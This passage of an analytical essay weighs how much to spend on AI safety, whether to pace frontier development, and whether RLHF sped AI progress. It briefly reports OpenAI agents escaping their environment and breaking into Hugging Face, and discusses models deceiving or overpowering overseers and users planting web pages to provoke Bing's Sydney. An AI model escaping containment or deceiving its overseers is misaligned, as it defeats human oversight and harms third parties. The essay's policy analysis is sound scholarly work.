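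Jones has continued to argue for large sums. When he presented the paper in August 2025, he described $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of US GDP, as straightforward to justify. He told Stanford's business school in an interview that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson 2026). According to the article, his minimum is 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

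Even where the optimal spending in the corrected model is zero, a small budget could be worthwhile. In the formula, the first billion dollars is hardly more productive than the hundredth, but real funders can start with the most promising projects, which may reduce the risk far more per dollar than a programme that costs a tenth of the economy. At the official value of a life, removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth $33 trillion for about 330 million Americans. A project costing $1 billion breaks even if it lowers that risk by about one chance in 3.3 million.

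### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley start from a list of specific measures. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they calculate that an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one of these catastrophes within a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

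Shulman and Thornley's package includes vaccine development, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Because such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, this is worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. At a discount rate of 7 percent, the benefit is still worth $646 billion. About 80 percent of it goes to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone exceeds the cost.

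Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out the distant future. If the loss of all future generations is overwhelmingly bad, a government should impose almost any burden on its citizens for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction, and voters would not accept that. Policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would burden them much less. Shulman and Thornley think these policies would achieve nearly as much, because the measures that reduce extinction risk most also save present lives cheaply.

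AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package, or $1 billion a year. The estimated 0.1-point reduction in risk covers all the measures together, so it doesn't show what the AI portion would achieve. It also assumes more than 20 times as much risk reduction per dollar as Jones's baseline. That might be reasonable for a short list of the best projects, but Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that they don't fully defend their estimate. They ask readers to imagine many worlds consistent with current evidence, and think it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

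### Present spending on AI safety

Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year, but that figure is now out of date. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers, lists about $550 million in philanthropic funding for 2025 and projects about $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another, and many of the figures are the compilers' best guesses.

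The expected total for 2026 already exceeds the $1 billion a year in Shulman and Thornley's package. But it is only about 0.006 percent of US GDP, less than 1/170 of Jones's minimum of 1 percent. Philanthropy could grow quickly. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American giving if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. That money would go to causes of every kind, and even all of it would be about an eighth of Jones's minimum. This money would also leave safety funders dependent on the stock-market value of the companies whose products worry them.

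These totals exclude spending by governments and AI companies. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). At that rate, a company with a research compute bill of $30 billion a year would spend as much on safety as all the listed philanthropists combined. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes another large expense that grant totals exclude. Company spending could therefore narrow the gap considerably, though it probably includes more work that also improves the companies' products.

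### When safety money also advances capability

Jones treats all safety spending as protective and assumes that neither its size nor its purpose affects when powerful AI arrives. In the accounting identity N = r − a(m − b), a is therefore zero and the net effect is r. Lashkari questions whether anyone can separate decisions about safety from decisions about AI development, since most proposals for making AI safer also affect how it develops.

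In the first version of the foundation's reliability project example, a week of acceleration left only 42.5 percent of the direct benefit. In the corrected model, the best share of GDP to spend on safety at a 10 percent risk is 15.8 percent. If all safety spending lost as much of its benefit to acceleration as this project did, that share would fall to about 6.5 percent.

Spending would stop being worthwhile once acceleration cancelled about 76 percent of the direct benefit. Each dollar would still make the world a little safer, but not by enough to justify its cost. If acceleration cancelled more than the whole benefit, spending would increase the risk, and a larger budget would do more harm. The same condition applies to a result in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026): committing compute to safety before anyone knows how well the research will work has little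 downside "unless safety work also advances capability".

Acceleration might not be harmful in Jones's original setting. If a month of delay removes a twentieth of the total risk, as in the foundation's example, and the total risk is only 1 percent, then m is 0.05 points. For people alive today, b could be as high as 0.06 points if AI's cures came immediately, in which case a week of acceleration would slightly help them. People who think the risk is high have the strongest reason both to spend heavily on safety and to avoid projects that speed up AI.

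### How much risk a dollar removes

The estimates of effectiveness are assumptions. Jones's k, the fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, does not come from data on past safety research. He tries values from zero to 99 percent and treats each as equally likely, which favours spending. With a 10 percent risk and the full cost counted, the best share of GDP to spend is 7.2 percent when k is 20 percent, but zero when k is below about 15 percent. Jones's distribution gives only a 15 percent chance that k is that low.

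Someone unsure even of k's order of magnitude might instead treat every tenfold range as equally likely. If k lies between 0.1 and 99 percent, this gives about a 73 percent chance that it is below 15 percent. Neither distribution is based on measurements, but with the other assumptions unchanged, the best choice is usually to spend trillions of dollars a year under the first and nothing under the second.

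Lashkari compares Jones's calculations to show how much depends on this term. Jones offers a cautious rule of thumb in which 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level. Lashkari calculates that, with a 1 percent risk, this rule supports spending about $1,000 a person, while the baseline model supports nearly $14,000. At the model's recommended budget, 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by about 0.28 percent, almost 28 times as much as under the rule of thumb.

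Lashkari suggests two ways to allow for such uncertainty. Society could choose the budget that does best under the worst plausible probabilities. That means spending more if the worst case is a high risk that money can reduce, and less if it is that money achieves nothing. Society could also adjust the budget as it learns more about the technology and the danger. Jones's model includes only one decision, so it leaves out the value of a small programme that would show whether a larger one could work.

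A funder can decide on the next grant without knowing what spending a year's GDP would achieve. But evidence that a method makes today's models behave better does not show how much it lowers the chance of extinction, and the break-even reduction in risk, one in 3.3 million per billion dollars, is far too small to measure directly. Jones's presentation does not settle which measures would work. The first possibility it lists is to slow down and invest in safety research, which would take time as well as money.

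## The case for slowing development to gain time for safety research

More money may not make AI safe if safety research also needs more time. In 2026, several groups proposed pacing frontier AI development to give researchers that time.

Events that summer strengthened the case for slowing down. AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress was speeding up. A group of OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

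### The 2026 proposals

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July with signatures from 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask for a slowdown yet, but wanted the option of one to gain time to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight, according to the text reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary that endorsed the request.

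A week later, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 75 percent figure, described ways the government could act in *How to pace the US frontier*. The simplest is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, during which companies would use all their computing power (compute) to serve customers. The government could also require companies to devote minimum shares of compute to certain uses, such as 70 percent to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Or it could let companies automate AI research only with models at least nine months old. The group preferred a limit on risk itself, though it thought this option would be the hardest to carry out. Outside assessors would check that each company caused, for example, less than a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe a month.

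Compute reserved for safety research could also advance capabilities, since a company could label its capability research as safety work. The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to publish the results and most of the code from this part of their compute. A company that used it to improve its products would then bear the whole cost but share the gains with its competitors. Even so, the group assumes that the 25 percent of compute spent on safety would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5 percent spent on them directly, which would double the effective amount of capability research.

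The group would use the time to improve security against theft and to let society adjust. It would also use increasingly capable AI systems for work on alignment and governance, and try to turn the American rules into an international agreement.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a frontier AI company, argued for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in significant ways. He compares studying them to learn about dangerous AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can now learn a great deal from current models about how alignment goes wrong. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. He also wants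 time for the public to debate how society should use AI.

In November, Dario Amodei rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed risk assessments, outside testing, and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version. Häggström was unimpressed. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

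Forecasts of the delay support part of this criticism. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would postpone them by about two and four weeks, respectively.

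Amodei and the AI Futures Project also disagree about how much time researchers need. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years, and would pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting capability research to 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would gain about a year. They expect a year to be too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to set up a more durable agreement.

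### What a month of delay is worth

Gan's model of risk ceilings and development deadlines gives one way to calculate what this time is worth. In the model, a lab at full speed gives 45 percent of its compute to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. Its compute doubles every six months, and better models make capability research faster, so progress accelerates. The lab takes 18 months to reach AI that outperforms top experts, and it makes half of that progress in the last 3 months. About three-quarters of the cumulative hazard also falls in those 3 months.

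Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which protects every later model. The hazard in any month is

λ = (h + k × v) × exp(−S)

Here h is the state hazard of operating the current model, k is the step hazard of each unit of capability gained, and v is the speed at which capability rises. During a pause, v is zero, so development adds no step hazard. The state hazard remains but falls as researchers learn.

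The reduction in cumulative hazard from a short pause, per month, is then

g × A − w

where g is the knowledge gained in a month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of waiting with the current model. At the start, g is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, which gives the value of 0.117 reported earlier. This assumes that the lab keeps spending its usual 5 percent on safety.

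If the lab moves its capability-research compute to safety during a one-month pause, safety research gets 11 times as much compute. Gan assumes strongly diminishing returns, so the speed of learning only slightly more than doubles. The pause would then reduce cumulative hazard by 0.255 and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 68 percent. With the usual level of safety research, the same pause would lower it to 72 percent. If the freed compute goes to customers instead, learning falls to half its usual speed.

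With the usual safety effort, a pause starts to add risk at month 15.9. This point moves to month 16.7 if the compute freed by the pause goes to safety, and to month 14.8 if it goes to customers.

None of these figures is estimated from data. The AI Futures Project offered the 75 percent risk "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how hard alignment is. In the same example, risk limits imposed from outside cut the risk to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. Gan represents this as a year-long pause at the start of the period, then calculates how productive safety research must be to produce that result, which gives the 8.3 percent reduction in later hazard per month. Because the model assumes that a year of delay is worth a great deal, it cannot confirm that judgment, but it can show what the judgment implies for other policies.

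For instance, if a one-year pause leaves a 40 percent risk, the same formula gives 18 percent after two years and 8 percent after three. On these numbers, Amodei's extra year or two would remove much of the risk, but what remained would not be very small. His waiting period would reduce the risk less. Even if the whole 3.5-to-5-month delay came at the start, when delay reduces risk most, the risk would fall only to 60–64 percent, and Lifland's estimates imply that much of the delay would come later.

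The AI Futures Project would prefer most of the extra time to come late, when more capable AI systems can help with safety research. Bostrom's case for pausing once a superintelligent system exists relies on a similar gain in the productivity of safety research. But in Gan's scenario, starting early is usually better. A year-long pause with the freed compute moved to safety lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent if it starts immediately, and no later start lowers it further. This holds even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period.

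Delaying the pause helps noticeably only if half of the early knowledge also stops applying to later models. In that case, the best pause begins at about month 9 and leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. Three percentage points is a small gain for a plan that requires a government to act at the right moment, just before progress becomes very fast.

### Learning first, then catching up

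A regulator might want to promise that the monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and that a rival will not have time to take the lead. Gan sets the ceiling at about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies and allows every stage of development to arrive at most 12 months late. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all of the lab's compute, so the work needs at least 17 months, which is longer than the permitted delay.

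Gan proposes that the lab spend all its compute on safety research for a year, without advancing capability. The lab then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, one year late. Because its compute has quadrupled by then, following that path takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This policy keeps the monthly risk under the ceiling even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as assumed. The risk of catastrophe over the whole period is 8 percent in that case, and 2 percent if research is as productive as assumed.

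This leaves customers without AI services for 30 months. Gan estimates that they lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. The percentage is low because compute and model quality keep growing, so the later years account for most of the five-year total. The loss is still about 1.8 times the value they would have received in the first two years.

A version that sacrifices less service starts with 7.5 months of learning, then gives customers 39 percent of the compute while development catches up. It loses 4.1 percent of services over five years and leaves an 8 percent risk, which is exactly the ceiling. It would therefore break the promise to stay within that ceiling if safety research were any less productive than assumed.

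The plan also needs someone to keep paying for compute. In the stricter version, the lab's compute must grow 32-fold over 30 months without customers. Gan assumes compute grows at the same rate under any policy, but a real company without revenue would need enormous sums from investors or the government. If growth slowed, repeating the development path would take a larger share of the compute and leave less for safety.

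### How productive safety research has to be

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the next table applies Gan's formula to other productivity levels, keeping the full-speed risk at 75 percent. In each case, the lab pauses for a year at the start, continues its usual safety effort during the pause, and then resumes its original path. The last column shows when a short pause would begin to add risk.

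| Productivity compared with Gan's assumption | Risk after a year-long pause | Short pause adds risk from |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as high | 17% | month 16.6 |
| The same | 40% | month 15.9 |
| Half | 57% | month 14.8 |
| A tenth | 72% | month 10 |
| Zero | 76% | the start |

An early pause lowers the risk in this scenario as long as research is at least about 2 percent as productive as assumed, because the first model is not very dangerous to keep running. How much it helps is far less certain, and at a tenth of the assumed productivity, a year's delay to the whole frontier removes only 3 points of risk. A late pause, at month 15, helps only if research is at least about 60 percent as productive as assumed.

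Low productivity can also make a regulator's promises impossible to keep. Below 57 percent of the assumed level, no policy can satisfy both the ceiling and the one-year limit on delay. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan's results leave open whether one can. A lab that simply slows down whenever it reaches the ceiling would be 25 months late at half the assumed productivity, and 52 months late at a quarter. A government that had promised to limit the risk would then have to give up its lead or break that promise.

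Amodei argues that current models are much better to study than those of 2023. This is a good reason to expect that safety research has become more productive, but it doesn't establish how productive the research is now.

A risk ceiling also requires a way to measure the hazard. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes the ability to restrain development from the ability to track how dangerous it is. A regulator might have the first without the second. By November, a writer for the AI Futures Project was arguing against the approach the group had called ideal in August. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, says that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on judgment while companies pressed them to approve,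 and they could end up approving development that continues as before. Limits on compute are easier to check, but they fix the pace of development rather than the level of risk, which would then depend on how productive safety research turns out to be.

### The case against slowing down

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slower development can mean more time at each dangerous level of technology. Gan's model supports early pauses because safety knowledge can grow while capability stands still. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's balanced case, however, whatever makes the technology safe advances with it, so a pause would stop both. Amodei's view of 2023 partly supports Trammell and Aschenbrenner, since he thinks alignment researchers needed better models before extra time could help them much.

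Gan tests the extreme case in which safety research achieves nothing. If minimum compute shares add an extra year spread over the period, the risk of catastrophe rises from 75 to about 80 percent. If labs must instead do their research with models 21 months old, it rises to about 92 percent, because most of the delay comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

Even then, a year-long pause at the start lowers the risk by almost 5 points. The lab's compute keeps growing during the pause, so the lab passes through the more dangerous levels faster afterwards. But this benefit depends on each step being no more dangerous when taken quickly. If hurried steps are more dangerous, catching up quickly could add risk. This is a common worry about an overhang, where compute accumulates during a pause and then drives a sudden burst of progress.

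Both the choice of rule and the length of the delay therefore matter. Across ten versions of the model with different assumptions about safety research, minimum compute shares always lower the risk, by between 15 and 71 points. The effect of the rule about older models ranges from lowering the risk by 36 points to raising it by 12. Amodei's waiting period is a much shorter version of that rule and also tends to add time late. It would work best if safety research becomes more productive as models improve, which the AI Futures Project expects.

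Others object that rivals may use the delay to catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. It expects China would take about a year to catch up if US development halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. It adds that racing might not protect the lead, since American companies' security is too weak to stop a foreign state from stealing their best models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

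These replies support a delay of only about a year. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, and a delay that long would require China's agreement. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years or even decades, but warns that if the agreement collapsed, it could release a large stock of unused compute. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt progress and resume later in a worse position. Leicht is more open to pacing, but complains that nobody has settled what it means in practice.

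Some opponents fear that a temporary halt would become permanent. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks this is unlikely because people would not forget a technology that could do them so much good. On this view, the worry is like refusing to let someone put out a fire on your clothes for fear of never getting warm again. The comparison assumes that the danger is obvious and severe, which many opponents of a halt dispute.

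Development may also accelerate less sharply than the scenario assumes. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues see evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but think it less clear how much this will speed up gains in capability. When Gan doubles the length of the period to 36 months, the policy of learning first works with research that is 59 percent as productive as assumed, instead of 69 percent. But customers lose much more, 43 percent of five-year services, because they now get nothing for four years.

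Delay also postpones medical benefits. Amodei, who supports pacing, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. By the earlier conversion, the lives lost in a month of delay equal about 0.06 percentage points of extinction risk for people now alive. A month of delay at the start of Gan's scenario lowers that risk by 2.9 points, nearly 50 times as much. But if the risk at full speed is 10 percent and safety research is a tenth as productive as assumed, the month lowers the risk by only about 0.07 points. For someone who counts only existing people, that reduction and the lives lost nearly cancel.

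For the foundation considering the reliability project, a week's acceleration adds 0.67 points of risk under the first set of assumptions but about 0.015 under the second, before counting any benefits of earlier AI. If the project still cuts the risk by 0.2 points, it is clearly worthwhile under the second set. But a funder who thinks safety research is that unproductive should probably also expect the project to cut the risk by less than 0.2 points.

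## The case for safety research that also makes AI more useful

The foundation's reliability project is hypothetical, but reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a real example of such work. Researchers who feared an AI catastrophe developed it, and it later helped companies turn language models into products. Since 2023, several of the people involved have publicly debated whether it did more good than harm, and some have estimated how much it sped up AI development.

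### How RLHF works and why Christiano worked on it

A newly trained language model only predicts text. If a user types a question, the model may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. RLHF changes this in two steps. People first compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the better one, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual version, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

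1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

so a lead of one point means a 73 percent chance. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model until it tends to produce high-scoring answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the cost of getting the most out of human data at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

The main alternative to RLHF is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers. Much of the dispute is about how much RLHF adds beyond imitation.

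Paul Christiano, whom TIME describes as one of the principal architects of RLHF, worked on the technique at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge a model's actions by their likely consequences, and then train the model to act in ways they judged good. He expected the basic version to run into trouble because people can't always tell what an action will lead to, and because a capable model might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers.

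Christiano wanted to work on remedies, such as having AI systems help people make the judgments. But most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they weren't interested in the difficulties that would come later. The remedies also required a working version of the basic method. His team began with simple tasks, and a larger team at OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Colleagues later applied the method to OpenAI's products.

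### Christiano's 2023 defence

Christiano first argues that researchers need basic solutions before they can make much progress on harder problems. Few people will care about a speculative flaw in RLHF if nobody has built RLHF or seen the flaw. Building it also tests predictions about how it will fail, and he thinks the safety community had been taking weak arguments about those failures too seriously.

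Two later methods, debate and recursive reward modelling, reuse the same parts because they also require models to learn from costly human judgments. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, people train AI assistants to help them evaluate other AI systems. Researchers who refused to work on anything commercially useful would also get little practice at putting ideas into real systems, which any alignment method will require.

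As for the harm, Christiano thought in early 2023 that RLHF still made little difference to companies' revenue, because imitation worked nearly as well. He expected that as RLHF became more valuable, more people would have had a reason to invent it anyway. He also dislikes delaying AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compares this to lobbying against a better tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones.

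But if others would have built RLHF anyway, they would have produced its benefits too. One critic argued that Christiano's work either made no difference or made him responsible for the acceleration. Christiano replied that most science and engineering matters because it makes things happen sooner, and that the good and bad effects of doing so need not be equal. His team worked on RLHF before it had much commercial value, and companies would have developed it once it did. If they would have done so three years later, just in time for the first successful chatbots, then his team's work gave safety researchers three more years to work on the next problem and gave the companies almost nothing.

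This argument holds only if the researchers could use those three years. Christiano says the objection he finds most compelling is that most of the follow-up work did poorly with models of GPT-3's size. He had expected methods such as debate to give interesting results with a much smaller model, but his estimate of the size needed was off by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could have waited for someone else to build RLHF and spent the time on ideas that suited small models.

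### Days, weeks or months

Christiano guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models made him one of the 100 people who most accelerated AI in those years, but not one of the top ten. He estimates that he sped it up by a few tenths of a percent, which perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days, though he calls these figures wild guesses. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days.

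Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks RLHF had a much larger effect through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. He guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, because it raised OpenAI's value and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited most of its success to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference from GPT-3. Christiano gave more weight to the chat format, easy access, and how much the underlying models had improved without the public noticing.

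Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing when Habryka explained that he estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. Ten billion dollars is 2 to 5 percent of that, which Christiano found plausible. Christiano guessed that such an increase might bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He thought powerful AI would have been delayed by one to four weeks if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

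Habryka thought the extra money would speed up powerful AI three to five times as much as average AI spending, because more of it would go to companies trying to build such systems directly. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race dramatically. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which makes RLHF's share at least 4 to 8 weeks. He raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after a report that it had reached 100 million monthly users within two months.

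Nobody in the discussion had a firm figure for total investment. Another participant thought the major technology companies would spend only about $50 billion on AI in 2023, because Habryka's total implied that each would hire tens of thousands of people. If total investment were $50 billion, $10 billion would be 20 percent of it, or 8 to 10 weeks at Christiano's rate. But someone who thinks Habryka's total is too high should probably lower the $10 billion as well.

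### Causes that add up to more than the whole

Christiano objected that Habryka's method would give credit for far more investment than anyone made. OpenAI's founding, Microsoft's willingness to fund it, Google's decision not to scale up its own models sooner, and the surprising success of the transformer (the design behind modern language models) also had large effects. If each were credited with a similar or larger sum, the total would exceed all the variation in investment.

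Habryka tried to show that his $10 billion figure for ChatGPT was plausible. He guessed that annual investment could vary by about half, depending on market conditions and on which products succeeded, and that products accounted for half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT's share would then be 8 to 20 percent, which seemed reasonable for the most successful AI product of the period.

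Christiano then pointed out that the budget was stricter than it needed to be, because independent causes combine by adding their variances rather than their effects. Suppose investment typically differs from its expected level by $100 billion, and the difference comes from 100 independent causes of equal size. Each cause then shifts investment up or down by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100², and most of the shifts cancel out. So something that explains only 1 percent of the variance can still shift investment by $10 billion.

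However, the causes of ChatGPT's success were not independent. Suppose it needed a strong model, RLHF, a chat interface and free access to succeed. Removing RLHF would lose the whole $10 billion, but so would removing any of the other three, so crediting each ingredient with $10 billion would give a total of $40 billion. Each $10 billion figure is still correct for a person deciding whether to supply that one ingredient, which is the decision the accounting identity describes.

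Assuming that someone else would do the work causes the opposite error. If two teams are both ready to build RLHF, stopping either one changes nothing, so each can say it accelerates nothing, even though stopping both might delay the technology by months. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that something like this happened with ChatGPT. He notes that the people most likely to have built a chatbot if the ChatGPT team hadn't were also researchers who said they were motivated by alignment, and who also thought that someone else would do it. A foundation that makes one small grant can reasonably account for replacements, but one that funds much of a field should also ask what would happen without the whole field.

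Christiano prefers to ask how much investment ChatGPT brought forward, and by how long. He thinks that if ChatGPT had not alerted the public to what language models could do, GPT-4 probably would have. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. On that view, most of the $10 billion would soon have come anyway.

### Models with and without RLHF

Both sides cite comparisons between models to show how much RLHF contributed. The closest to a direct test compares two models that OpenAI released in 2022: text-davinci-002, trained with supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the RLHF model was better by a real but modest amount. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had instead trained it to imitate good conversations.

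OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, including the data. The earlier model had also learned from human feedback, because OpenAI apparently fine-tuned it on answers that human reviewers had rated highly. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the value of reinforcement learning than about the value of human ratings, and Christiano's research programme depended on both.

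Ngo cites a more striking result from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ngo says the larger model had already been through supervised fine-tuning, but the sentence he quotes from OpenAI calls it only "GPT-3". If it had no fine-tuning, the result shows the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The small model was also trained on the preferences of the same group of raters, which probably raised its ratings. Ngo accepts that correcting for this could greatly reduce the hundredfold difference.

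Habryka's best evidence is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostile and erratic replies in early 2023. Outside observers guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that companies needed RLHF to make a product they could sell. Others thought Microsoft had just done the supervised training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models trained without RLHF did not. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages to provoke it.

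Sydney does expose a weakness in Christiano's evidence. A company may care less about the average answer than about the worst answer a hostile user can get. RLHF could make a modest difference to average answers and a large difference to the worst ones, and tests on ordinary tasks would miss the larger effect. Settling the question would require releasing two otherwise identical chatbots to the public in the same way, one with RLHF and one with the best alternative.

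### What each side has to believe

In the identity N = r − a(m − b), RLHF is net positive if the risk it removes directly, r, is greater than the net harm from the acceleration, a(m − b). The table shows the break-even value of r in percentage points for three values of a month of delay from earlier sections (McAleese's, the foundation's and the one from the start of Gan's scenario). These figures leave out the value of getting AI's benefits sooner.

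| Acceleration | Month worth 0.08 points | Month worth 0.5 points | Month worth 2.9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days, in line with Christiano's guess for his own work | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| 4 weeks, the top of his range for ChatGPT | 0.07 | 0.46 | 2.7 |
| 8 weeks, from Habryka's estimates for RLHF | 0.15 | 0.92 | 5.3 |

With the middle value, someone who accepts Christiano's estimate that RLHF sped up AI by a few days needs to believe it removed at least 0.07 points of risk to consider it net positive. Someone who thinks the acceleration was eight weeks needs to believe it removed at least 0.92 points. If RLHF removed half a point, the two would reach opposite conclusions even if they disagreed only about the acceleration.

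Christiano and Habryka offered many guesses about a but none about r, even though r alone can settle the matter. A critic who thinks RLHF does nothing about the dangerous problems can set r at zero, which makes RLHF net negative even if it accelerates AI by only four days. Christiano agrees that most of the benefits are not real if the whole approach cannot work, but he doubts that anyone has shown that it cannot. He thinks existing arguments make it plausible that models would learn to deceive their overseers despite simple countermeasures, but cannot justify 90 percent confidence rather than 50. A commenter on *RLHF Is the Worst Possible Thing Done When Facing the Alignment Problem* suggests that disagreement about the method might disappear if the two sides shared a view of AI risk.

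The right value for m depends on which weeks the acceleration removed. Christiano argues that a week in 2018 was worth little because so few people were working to reduce the risk. If safety work grows in step with AI, bringing everything forward by a week loses one of those low-value weeks. But some preparation, such as training new researchers or passing laws, does not speed up when AI does. Every later stage of AI would then arrive with a week less of that preparation, and the loss could be closer to the values on the right of the table.

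Neither side's figures include every indirect effect. Habryka worried even more about the number of companies that ChatGPT drew into the race than about the weeks. Wei Dai has argued that solving visible problems may encourage developers to deploy models that still have problems they can't see.

### Slower progress now, more abrupt progress later

Christiano also argues that holding back RLHF would have delayed AI progress less than it seems, because people would have underestimated AI for longer, then rushed to invest once they realised their mistake. Progress would have been slower at first and more abrupt later. Critics make the same overhang argument against pauses.

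The same applies to spending. Christiano thinks it would be significantly better if the training runs that produce transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion. If the most anyone could spend on a run is $100 billion, developers starting from $1 billion could quickly scale up a hundredfold, while developers starting from $10 billion could quickly scale up only tenfold. He expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to dangerous, so he especially wants that stage to last. He concludes that these effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI progress by avoiding RLHF.

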